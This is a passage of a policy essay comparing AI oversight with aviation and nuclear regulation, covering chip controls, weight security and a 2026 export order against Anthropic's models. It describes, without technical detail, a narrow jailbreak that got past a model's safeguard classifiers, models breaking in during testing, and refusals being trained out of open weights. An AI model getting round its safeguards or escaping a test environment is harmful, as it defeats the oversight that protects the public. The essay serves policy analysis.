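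The largest gap may be the period before release. An AI model can do serious harm before any customer uses it, as the break-ins during tests showed, and it can speed up AI research without leaving the company. Anthropic's six-monthly reports would cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones, but much could change between reports. OpenAI would have outsiders periodically assess highly capable internal models, but its incident-reporting duty mentions only "deployed models", so it might not cover an escape during testing. The FAA is stricter than either, since even a manufacturer's test flights need a certificate or permit. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to show that its test environment was secure before giving a powerful model hacking tasks.

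### Should regulators monitor models instead of testing them?

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026) that governments put too much emphasis on testing before release. He co-founded several technology companies, including Arena, which ranks AI models. He points out that no tester can anticipate every task, setting and tool, including tools that don't exist yet. He would use tests as a baseline and rely mainly on continuous, independent assessment of how systems behave in the real world. Developers would have heavier duties as their systems became more autonomous and influential, and would get some legal protection if they monitored in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed problems quickly.

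This is convincing for most of what AI does. A model that gives bad tax advice to one customer in 10,000 will probably pass any reasonable test, and only monitoring will reveal the pattern. Stoica's comparison with people is less convincing. Society can wait for a person to commit a crime because one person can usually do only limited damage, and even so it bans people from keeping nerve gas at all. He also thinks regulation should cover only conduct that would be illegal for a human. Automated AI research is one of the four dangers on Anthropic's list, but it is legal for humans, so a regulator following that principle could do little about it.

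Aviation regulators use both methods. They approve the design, then collect fault reports for as long as the aircraft flies. Monitoring can also fail. After the MAX crashes, Congress ordered a review of Boeing's internal system for managing safety and its effect on the company's culture. Twenty-four experts began the review in February 2023 and made 53 recommendations a year later. While they were still finishing the report, a door panel blew out of a 737-9.

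## How are nuclear materials controlled, and could AI be controlled the same way?

Nuclear regulators, unlike aviation regulators, decide who may have a material at all. In the United States, only the government was allowed to have nuclear materials at first.

### From state monopoly to licenses

The U.S. Congress passed its first nuclear law, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a year after American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Legislators had ample evidence of what the weapon could do but knew little about the technology's other effects. Congress wrote in the law's opening lines that the effect of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined" and that it would have to revise the law from time to time.

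Despite that uncertainty, Congress chose the strictest controls available. It passed a law that put the production, ownership and use of fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb) under government control, and created an Atomic Energy Commission to run the program. Companies could work in the commission's plants only as contractors. The law also stopped officials from sharing nuclear secrets with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain tested its own in 1952. The monopoly kept the material out of private hands at home but did little to stop capable states abroad from building bombs.

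Congress loosened the monopoly in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, mainly because it wanted private companies to build power stations. The act let companies own reactors under license, but the government still owned the fuel. Congress ended that compulsory ownership in August 1964, 18 years after imposing it, according to a note in the U.S. Code. This history offers some reassurance that strict early rules can be undone, though slowly.

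A U.S. company needs a license to own, hold or transfer "special nuclear material", which means plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian users, can add other materials to the list without a new statute. Under the U.S. Code, it must first find that the material can release substantial amounts of atomic energy and that listing it serves the common defense. It must also get the president's written consent and give Congress 30 days to review the decision. The commission has not added any materials, and physicists have found few new candidates. A similar list for AI would need changes every year, and a procedure with that many steps might be too slow.

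### Guards, scales and secrets

The protection rules get stricter as the amount and quality of the material increase. The strictest American rules for civilian sites start at 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235) or 2 kilograms of plutonium. A site with that much must have armed guards and several barriers, and must search people and vehicles as they leave.

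Operators also have to account for the material by weight. At the end of each period they work out

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

and investigate if the result is larger than measurement errors can explain. This catches an insider who takes a few grams a week, whom the guards might never notice.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian sites in countries without nuclear weapons to check that they don't divert material to military use, as Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) explains. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, those countries promise not to build a bomb and accept the inspections. Inspectors compare a site's records with their own measurements and install seals and cameras.

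The IAEA bases its monitoring on the "significant quantity", roughly enough material that someone might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal would make a ball about 9 centimeters across. The agency aims to notice within about a month if that much goes missing in a form ready for weapons use, because turning it into a bomb could take about that long.

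A countable quantity lets governments measure material instead of arguing about intentions. Two governments that distrust each other can agree on whether 8 kilograms of nuclear material are missing, even if they never agree on whether a third wants a bomb. The agency can also use the figure to work out how often to visit a plant and how precisely to measure, but nobody has found a comparable figure for AI.

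Even plutonium can't be counted exactly. A large plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel may handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1% comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Some critics think the thresholds are too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms. Inspectors can only measure material they know about. Iraq ran a secret enrichment program while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and the agency learned the program's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. It then drew up a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that sign it.

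The last part of the regime is secrecy, which has been the weakest control. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as "restricted data" from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government document. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after others published similar information. In the 1960s a government laboratory had asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a workable design in under three years, though they could not have built it without plutonium.

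Nuclear weapons have spread less than people expected. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary in the 1960s, thought eight more countries might have them by 1973. Of those eight, only China, India and Israel have them now, and South Africa built a few and then dismantled them. Alliances helped, because countries such as Germany and Japan could rely on American protection. But a government that later decided it wanted weapons still had to get the nuclear material.

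### What would play the part of uranium?

A frontier model is a set of weights, and building and running it takes chips, algorithms and skilled people. To control AI the way nuclear materials are controlled, a regulator would need at least one of these four things to be scarce, easy to detect and hard to copy.

| | Scarcity | Detectability | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | Few countries can make it | Good for large plants, poor for small shielded amounts | Impossible; every kilogram has to be produced |
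| AI chips | Few companies can make the best ones, but they sell millions | Good for large clusters, poor for single chips | Very hard without an advanced factory |
| Model weights | A few developers hold the strongest | Poor; a theft leaves nothing missing | Trivial |
| Algorithms | Scarce only while they stay secret | Almost none | Trivial for an expert |
| Skilled people | Scarce and expensive | Easy to find, hard to keep from moving | Years of training, unless AI can do the work |

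Chips are AI's closest match to nuclear materials. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison overall, but it describes a concentrated supply chain in which Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Big clusters of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much power. By a rough calculation, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city.

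Smaller numbers of chips are harder to track. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of anyone diverting the company's chips to China. On December 1, 2026, he told Congress under oath that it had happened, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026). Nuclear operators also lose track of material, but they have to report it, whereas nobody keeps an equivalent record for chips.

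People can also use chips remotely, unlike uranium. An engineer in Shanghai can train a model on a cluster in Malaysia with only data crossing the border. However, chips go out of date within several years, so a government that started tracking only new ones would soon cover most of the useful stock. Plutonium made in the 1940s still needs guarding because plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

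Model weights stop being scarce once someone copies them. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inventory checks can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but they can't detect copied weights because the originals are still there. Physical protection works better. A developer can keep the weights on a few isolated machines and limit how fast data can leave them. At 10 megabits per second, a terabyte takes about nine days to transfer, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in 2025. But these protections can't control the copies that exist after even one successful theft or deliberate publication.

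Algorithms resemble the bomb designs that the secrecy laws failed to contain, and failing to contain them has worse consequences. A bomb design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, but a better training method lets people train more capable models on chips they already own. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for anyone to use. Developers now keep more of their methods secret, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report on its research. But researchers who change jobs still take their ideas with them, and inspectors have no way to search for those.

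Skilled people are scarce and can't be copied, so a state could in theory try to control them, but nuclear history is discouraging. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for enrichment machines from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons program. The United States requires security clearances for people who work with restricted data, but it doesn't license physicists, and AI Frontiers notes that nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. A democracy that stopped AI researchers from changing employers or countries would badly damage its universities and companies. Such controls would also become less effective as AI took over more of the research.

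The remaining option is to count and license chips and to keep model weights secure for as long as possible. Most of the main proposals for nuclear-style control of AI take this approach.

### Treating chips like enriched uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief. Under their plan, governments would track chip shipments, keep inventories, share reports of suspicious orders, and require chips that can report their location. Developers would protect their model weights from theft and screen users, much as companies that make synthetic DNA can refuse orders for known pathogens.

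The plan is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect it to stop China. For rival powers they rely on deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would spy on the project, then sabotage it secretly, then attack its data centers openly with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, with missiles. Knowing this is supposed to deter every state from trying to build such an AI.

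Deterring rivals by threatening to attack their AI projects is less stable than nuclear deterrence in one respect. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a state could easily misjudge how close a rival is to a breakthrough, and attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections and clear warnings to reduce that risk. Satellites can spot large data centers but can't detect better algorithms.

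Their case for controlling chips rests partly on a correlation of more than 95% between the computing used to train a model and its results on standard tests, among models trained with up to about 10²⁵ operations. Kaplan says better algorithms have since contributed more than extra computing to the growth in what models can do. Computing still matters a great deal to the leading developers, but an inspector can learn less about the danger by counting chips than by weighing nuclear material.

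Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would go further in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) He wants to prevent superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, with legal limits on computing:

- at most 10²⁷ operations in total behind any AI output, including the training
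- at most 10²⁰ operations per second while the system runs, about the theoretical peak of 100,000 H100s

Developers would report their computing above 10²⁵ operations. China and the United States would each have to decide not to build superintelligence and then agree on how to check each other.

Aguirre argues that chips may be easier to control than uranium because manufacturers can build locks into them. A lock could stop a chip from working in the wrong place or connecting with chips outside an approved list. It could also require new permission after a set amount of computing, so a regulator could turn off a model by withholding permission, whereas stolen plutonium can't be disabled remotely. Phones already use similar locks, and Aguirre also argues that today's AI chips have enough of the hardware for a first version. However, a state with good laboratories might break the locks, and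 chips from Chinese factories would have them only if China agreed.

He concedes that the limits would have to fall as algorithms improve. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need 10²⁵ in about two and a half years, near the bottom of his reporting range. Faster chips would also bring ever smaller clusters under the rules, which he expects to raise privacy objections. For systems below the limits, he would rely on licensing and on strict liability, under which developers pay for harm they cause even if they were not careless.

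### One project for the whole world

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, an international body that would be the only organization allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else. The strongest argument for this is that a company racing against others may lose its lead if it stops to make its model safer, while the consortium would have no competitors. Inspectors would also have a simpler job, because any large training run outside the consortium would be illegal, however dangerous it was.

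The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. An AI version would face the same difficulty, because the leading country would have to give up its advantage and the others would have to trust that it had done so.

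Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the national version, an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. China could see the site by satellite and would respond before it knew whether the project had succeeded, and many of the researchers would have to be Chinese citizens. An international body might provoke less fear, but whoever ran it would hold more power than any government, and no outside developer would be left to expose its mistakes. A state monopoly on AI would also be harder to accept than one on plutonium, because far more people want to use AI.

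### Too general and too quick to spread

A central argument against controlling AI like nuclear materials is that AI is much more widely useful. AI Frontiers points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry. Governments could build a cartel around nuclear materials because few businesses needed them. An "export cartel" also works only if outsiders can't get the product elsewhere, and chip controls give other countries a reason to develop their own chips. On this view, controls can delay AI's spread but can't prevent it permanently.

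Supporters of control could reply that nuclear law doesn't treat all uranium alike. Reactors run on fuel enriched to a few percent, and the toughest rules start at 20%. An AI law could likewise leave ordinary models alone. But a frontier model's harmless uses are hard to separate from its dangerous ones. The owner of highly enriched uranium can blend it with other uranium until it is useless for bombs but still works in a reactor. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but if the developer has published the weights, users can train the refusals away.

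AI Frontiers also argues that the value of AI rises gradually with capability, whereas even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. An old AI model is just worse than a new one. This holds for military and commercial competition, but less so for terrorism, because a model that can coach a beginner through making a pathogen stays dangerous even after better models appear. In June 2025, AI Frontiers considered it uncertain whether such dangers were real. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview has since reduced that doubt for cyberattacks, but not for biology.

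Abilities spread quickly, which is a harder problem for nuclear-style control. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and in December 2026 they are some months behind the strongest public models. Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months in October 2025. The leading developers also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the open models are further behind the best that exist. If the gap were six months, METR's current trend would make the leaders' time horizon about three times that of the open models. That would be a large commercial lead, but a regulator who saw a dangerous ability in a public model would have only six months before anyone could download a model with the same ability.

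The cost of training an AI system to a given level of ability also falls quickly. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, an ability that takes $100 million of computing today will take about $17 million next year, $2.8 million the year after and less than $500,000 in three years, even if chips get no cheaper. McNamara feared a wave of new nuclear states partly because the cost of a bomb might fall "by a factor of two to five times". The cost of training an AI system may fall by more than that in a single year. Newcomers also need data and expertise, but cost is the barrier that chip controls raise.

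So controls on chips and weights would probably delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months or a few years. As with the pause in Gan's model, the value of that delay depends on how people use the time. Software companies can fix many security flaws in six months, but protecting a population against new pathogens takes much longer.

### The November 2026 chip rule

American policy has moved toward controlling chips and away from listing model weights as a controlled item. On November 15, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule, effective November 19, on remote access to what it calls "super intelligence" chips (BIS, 2026).

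The rule narrows a gap in export controls that dates back to at least 2009. That year the bureau concluded that renting out computing power was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

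An exporter now needs a license for chips it knows will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion, but exempts many sales to companies with American headquarters.

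The threshold is the closest equivalent in American AI law to the IAEA's significant quantity, and it shows how poorly the idea transfers to AI. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, which is too slow to train a frontier model by today's methods. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year for two more years, they could train an equally capable model in under four months. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, will make no more bombs in 2028 than it would now. The cluster would also be hard to find, because it would draw only about one megawatt, which an ordinary industrial building might use.

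A customer could presumably stay below the limit by renting from several unconnected data centers. Because the rule adds up the computing in "linked" centers, splitting the work this way is harder for a single large training run than for many small jobs.

Under conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026, companies could seek licenses to sell certain advanced chips to China, as long as they shipped no more than half as many there as to customers in the United States. Such a rule makes sense for a valuable product when a government wants buyers to stay dependent on American suppliers. No government handles plutonium this way, and it would not make sense to do so, because plutonium could kill millions of people.

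### When did the AI Diffusion Rule end?

The November rule also repealed most of an earlier attempt to control AI models themselves. In BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have needed permission to send those weights to many countries. The rule exempted open-weight models, since a license can't stop people abroad from downloading a published file.

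The Government Accountability Office (GAO) legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect on May 12, 2026. Many accounts say it ended on May 13, 2025, when the Commerce Department announced its "rescission" in a press release, two days before companies would have had to start complying with most of it. But the department had only told its staff not to enforce the rule, and it told GAO that the press release merely began the process of repeal. GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress.

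The control on model weights legally ended on November 19, 2026, when the new rule took effect. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule removed the entry for weights from the list of controlled exports and also removed several license exceptions. For the previous 18 months, the control had been law, but nobody enforced it. When the administration restricted Anthropic's strongest models in June, it showed that it could use export powers against a model without relying on that entry.

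## What happened when the United States controlled AI models as exports?

For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to decide who could use two AI models that Anthropic was already selling. No US agency had done this before, and it is the closest the country has come to treating AI models as strategic materials.

### From launch to withdrawal

On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that appeared to seek help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

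Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with the administration.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a license and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within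 hours it shut off both models for everyone.

On June 26 Lutnick let about 100 vetted US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to watch for security problems and fix them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models, as The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026).

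### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's science council, gave the administration's side on June 13. He wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and that the government acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks thought the weakness was serious because only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities, and he accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He based his post on conversations with people inside and outside government, so at least part of his account is second-hand.

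Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a "narrow" jailbreak, a trick that unlocks one kind of help. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding and objected to the recall of a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

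Anthropic later tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the bypass would have given an attacker nothing that was not already available elsewhere.

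Anthropic had an interest in this result, but there is some outside support for it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and said they involved prompts for defensive work, according to Axios in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the federal center for AI standards, tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

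The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic described what Amazon's researchers had obtained, while Sacks was worried about what someone else might obtain by the same method. A small bypass can lead to a larger one, and three days after the launch, officials could not rule that out in this case.

The public still cannot settle the matter, because the government has not released its technical assessment and there is no agreed record of what officials asked Amodei to do or how he answered. It is also unclear why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users had no need to get around Fable 5's safeguards. One possible reason is that a group linked to China was suspected of having gained access to Mythos, according to an anonymous source cited by the news outlet Semafor. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak.

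### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department usually does this by publishing a rule. To act faster, it can send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license. It had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

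Lutnick's letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a license requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks there was some factual basis for using the second power, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that nobody had ever used this power to require a license for every foreigner in the world. The government could reply that a Russian intelligence officer can open an account from Canada.

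It is harder to show that using a model counts as an export. Under the rules on "deemed exports", a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. For example, a company might need a license to show a Chinese engineer in California the plans for a controlled machine. But someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, and the weights and source code stay on servers that Anthropic controls.

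Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, published on the website Lawfare, separates three things that the government might be controlling:

- The weights fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem.
- Some outputs might count as controlled technology, since the rules cover information necessary to develop or use certain items, such as software for cyberattacks.
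- Access to the running model is the most doubtful, because export law has not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software online.

Three days after the order, before its text was public, Rozenshtein called the legal authority for it "plausible". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), also published before the text was known, suggested that the department was relying on its power over weapons of mass destruction, which it had used for chips. That guess was wrong, but the article's broader point holds, since the department had sent many such letters and none with anything like this reach.

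*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, was written with access to the letter and is more skeptical. It cites a 2016 rule in which the department said that potential access to a technology does not "release" it. It also rejects the theory about outputs, because Lutnick's order named the two models but no particular outputs.

The department's best reply involves distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access might amount to handing over the technology. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rules don't cover that version. The comparison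 helps but doesn't settle the question, because distillation may recover much more of what makes a product valuable than reverse engineering usually does.

Two further facts count against the department. Since 2009 it had repeatedly said that remote access is not an export, and companies relied on that. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought the department lacked that power, although legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

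No court seems likely to settle the question soon. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later, leaving little for a judge to block. When the department restricted remote computing in November, it did so by requiring licenses to export the chips, so it did not need to treat using a computer as an export.

### The request to OpenAI

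On June 25, while Anthropic's models were still offline, news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the government. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Consistent with that, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the model's strongest version was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on a hacking benchmark while using about a third as many output tokens.

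OpenAI complied, starting with about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". He did not object to extensive safety testing, but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to the security publication teiss. OpenAI said such a process should not become the norm, partly because it kept the best tools from people defending computer systems. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9.

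| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's step | Legal order with penalties | Request |
| Timing | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Reason given | A reported way around the safeguards | Hacking ability comparable to Mythos |
| Access in the meantime | No customers for two weeks, then listed organizations (Mythos 5 only) | About 20 approved companies |
| Delay for the public | 19 days | 13 days |

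The White House denied that it had cleared the model. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), pointing to the June 2 executive order. That is formally correct, but OpenAI was deciding how to respond less than two weeks after the government had forced a rival's best models off the market. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, made the threat more explicit when he told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026).

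The request to OpenAI weakens the suspicion that the government was simply punishing Anthropic. People had reason to suspect this because the Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Sacks denied any connection. Both companies ended up with restrictions on models of similar ability, but Anthropic faced penalties while OpenAI could negotiate. OpenAI had previewed its model with officials for weeks, which may explain some of the difference, but Anthropic says it had also worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

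### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). By mid-October, it had not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" and notes that the public does not know which models it covers.

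Secret rules favor the large companies that have read them, because small developers can't prepare for a test without knowing what it contains. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the text released.

The framework may also affect America's allies. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not be able to test the two companies' new models. The institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June. Conner's list of unanswered questions includes whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the United States has given up a capable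 second tester of its companies' models.

Little is public about how the government has handled individual launches since August, so outsiders can't tell whether it still asks companies to hold models back or to choose their first customers from an approved list.

### How well did strategic control work?

The best case for the June order depends on what officials knew when they issued it. Anthropic itself had said that the underlying model could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model. A major investor in the company, which had good reason to want Fable 5 to succeed, had reported a way past its safeguards. Suspending the model would cost money and annoy customers, but the government could lift the suspension later, while nobody could undo an attack on a power grid or take back abilities that a rival had copied. As in the two-period example, a restriction that is easy to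 repeal can be worth imposing even when the probability of danger is low.

Congress had also given the government no power designed for this situation. Just Security argued that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department might only be able to issue one-off private orders. The order did lead Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and to offer the government earlier access to future models, along with computing power for testing them.

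This defense justifies a pause of a few days. It is weaker for a pause of 18 days, because the government could have run Anthropic's fairly simple comparison with other models itself. If officials ran it and found that Fable 5 gave attackers something new, they never said so.

The order's main strength was its speed, since it took effect three days after the launch and a new rule would have taken years. But a regulator can act quickly without being secretive. The FAA grounded the 737-9 a day after a panel blew out, and it published the problem and the inspections required before the aircraft could fly again. Six days after Lutnick's letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House still had to ask him what evidence he had relied on, whether he had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Their letter, published as Office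 of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contained 12 questions.

Kessler gave a partial answer in July. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon, and he named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI thought highly of its safeguards, even the original ones. Perhaps CAISI reached that view only after a closer look. Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export license applications, had not formally reviewed the order, and said no such review was required.

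The government had no published standard for how severe a jailbreak must be to justify a shutdown. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough, no developer could launch a frontier model, because every current safeguard has some weakness. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would score close to zero on the first measure. A shared scale would help, but the companies writing it would benefit from a lenient one, and the government would still have to decide which score justifies a shutdown.

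Anthropic could negotiate, but it had no quick way to appeal to anyone independent. The FRONTIER Act might not have helped much, because its bar on early court challenges could have lasted longer than the June order. But the act would at least have required the Commerce Secretary to show an imminent risk of catastrophe, and the public evidence did not show one.

The controls also hurt defenders. The organizations using Mythos 5 had passed Anthropic's vetting and were protecting their systems with it, but they lost access for at least two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the withdrawal also set back allies' cyber capabilities. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners after the controls ended. Nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unrepaired while the model was unavailable.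 Some of the harm is lasting, because the new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

The order was also poorly matched to the danger Sacks described. If Fable 5's safeguards were failing, an American criminal could exploit them as easily as a foreign one, but Lutnick's letter restricted only foreigners. Americans lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A company that checked passports could have complied by blocking only foreigners, including its own safety researchers, and American criminals would have kept their access. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes the problem to the use of export controls. These deal with things that cross borders, but in this case the model stayed in the United States while people elsewhere used it.

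## When should oversight move from the aviation model to the nuclear model?

The June 2026 order put two AI models under a form of strategic control before the government had said what would justify such control. Amodei suggested in an essay that month that measures stricter than aviation-style rules might be needed once the most powerful systems become "a threat to humanity rather than 'just' a threat to public safety".

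### What Amodei's test leaves undefined

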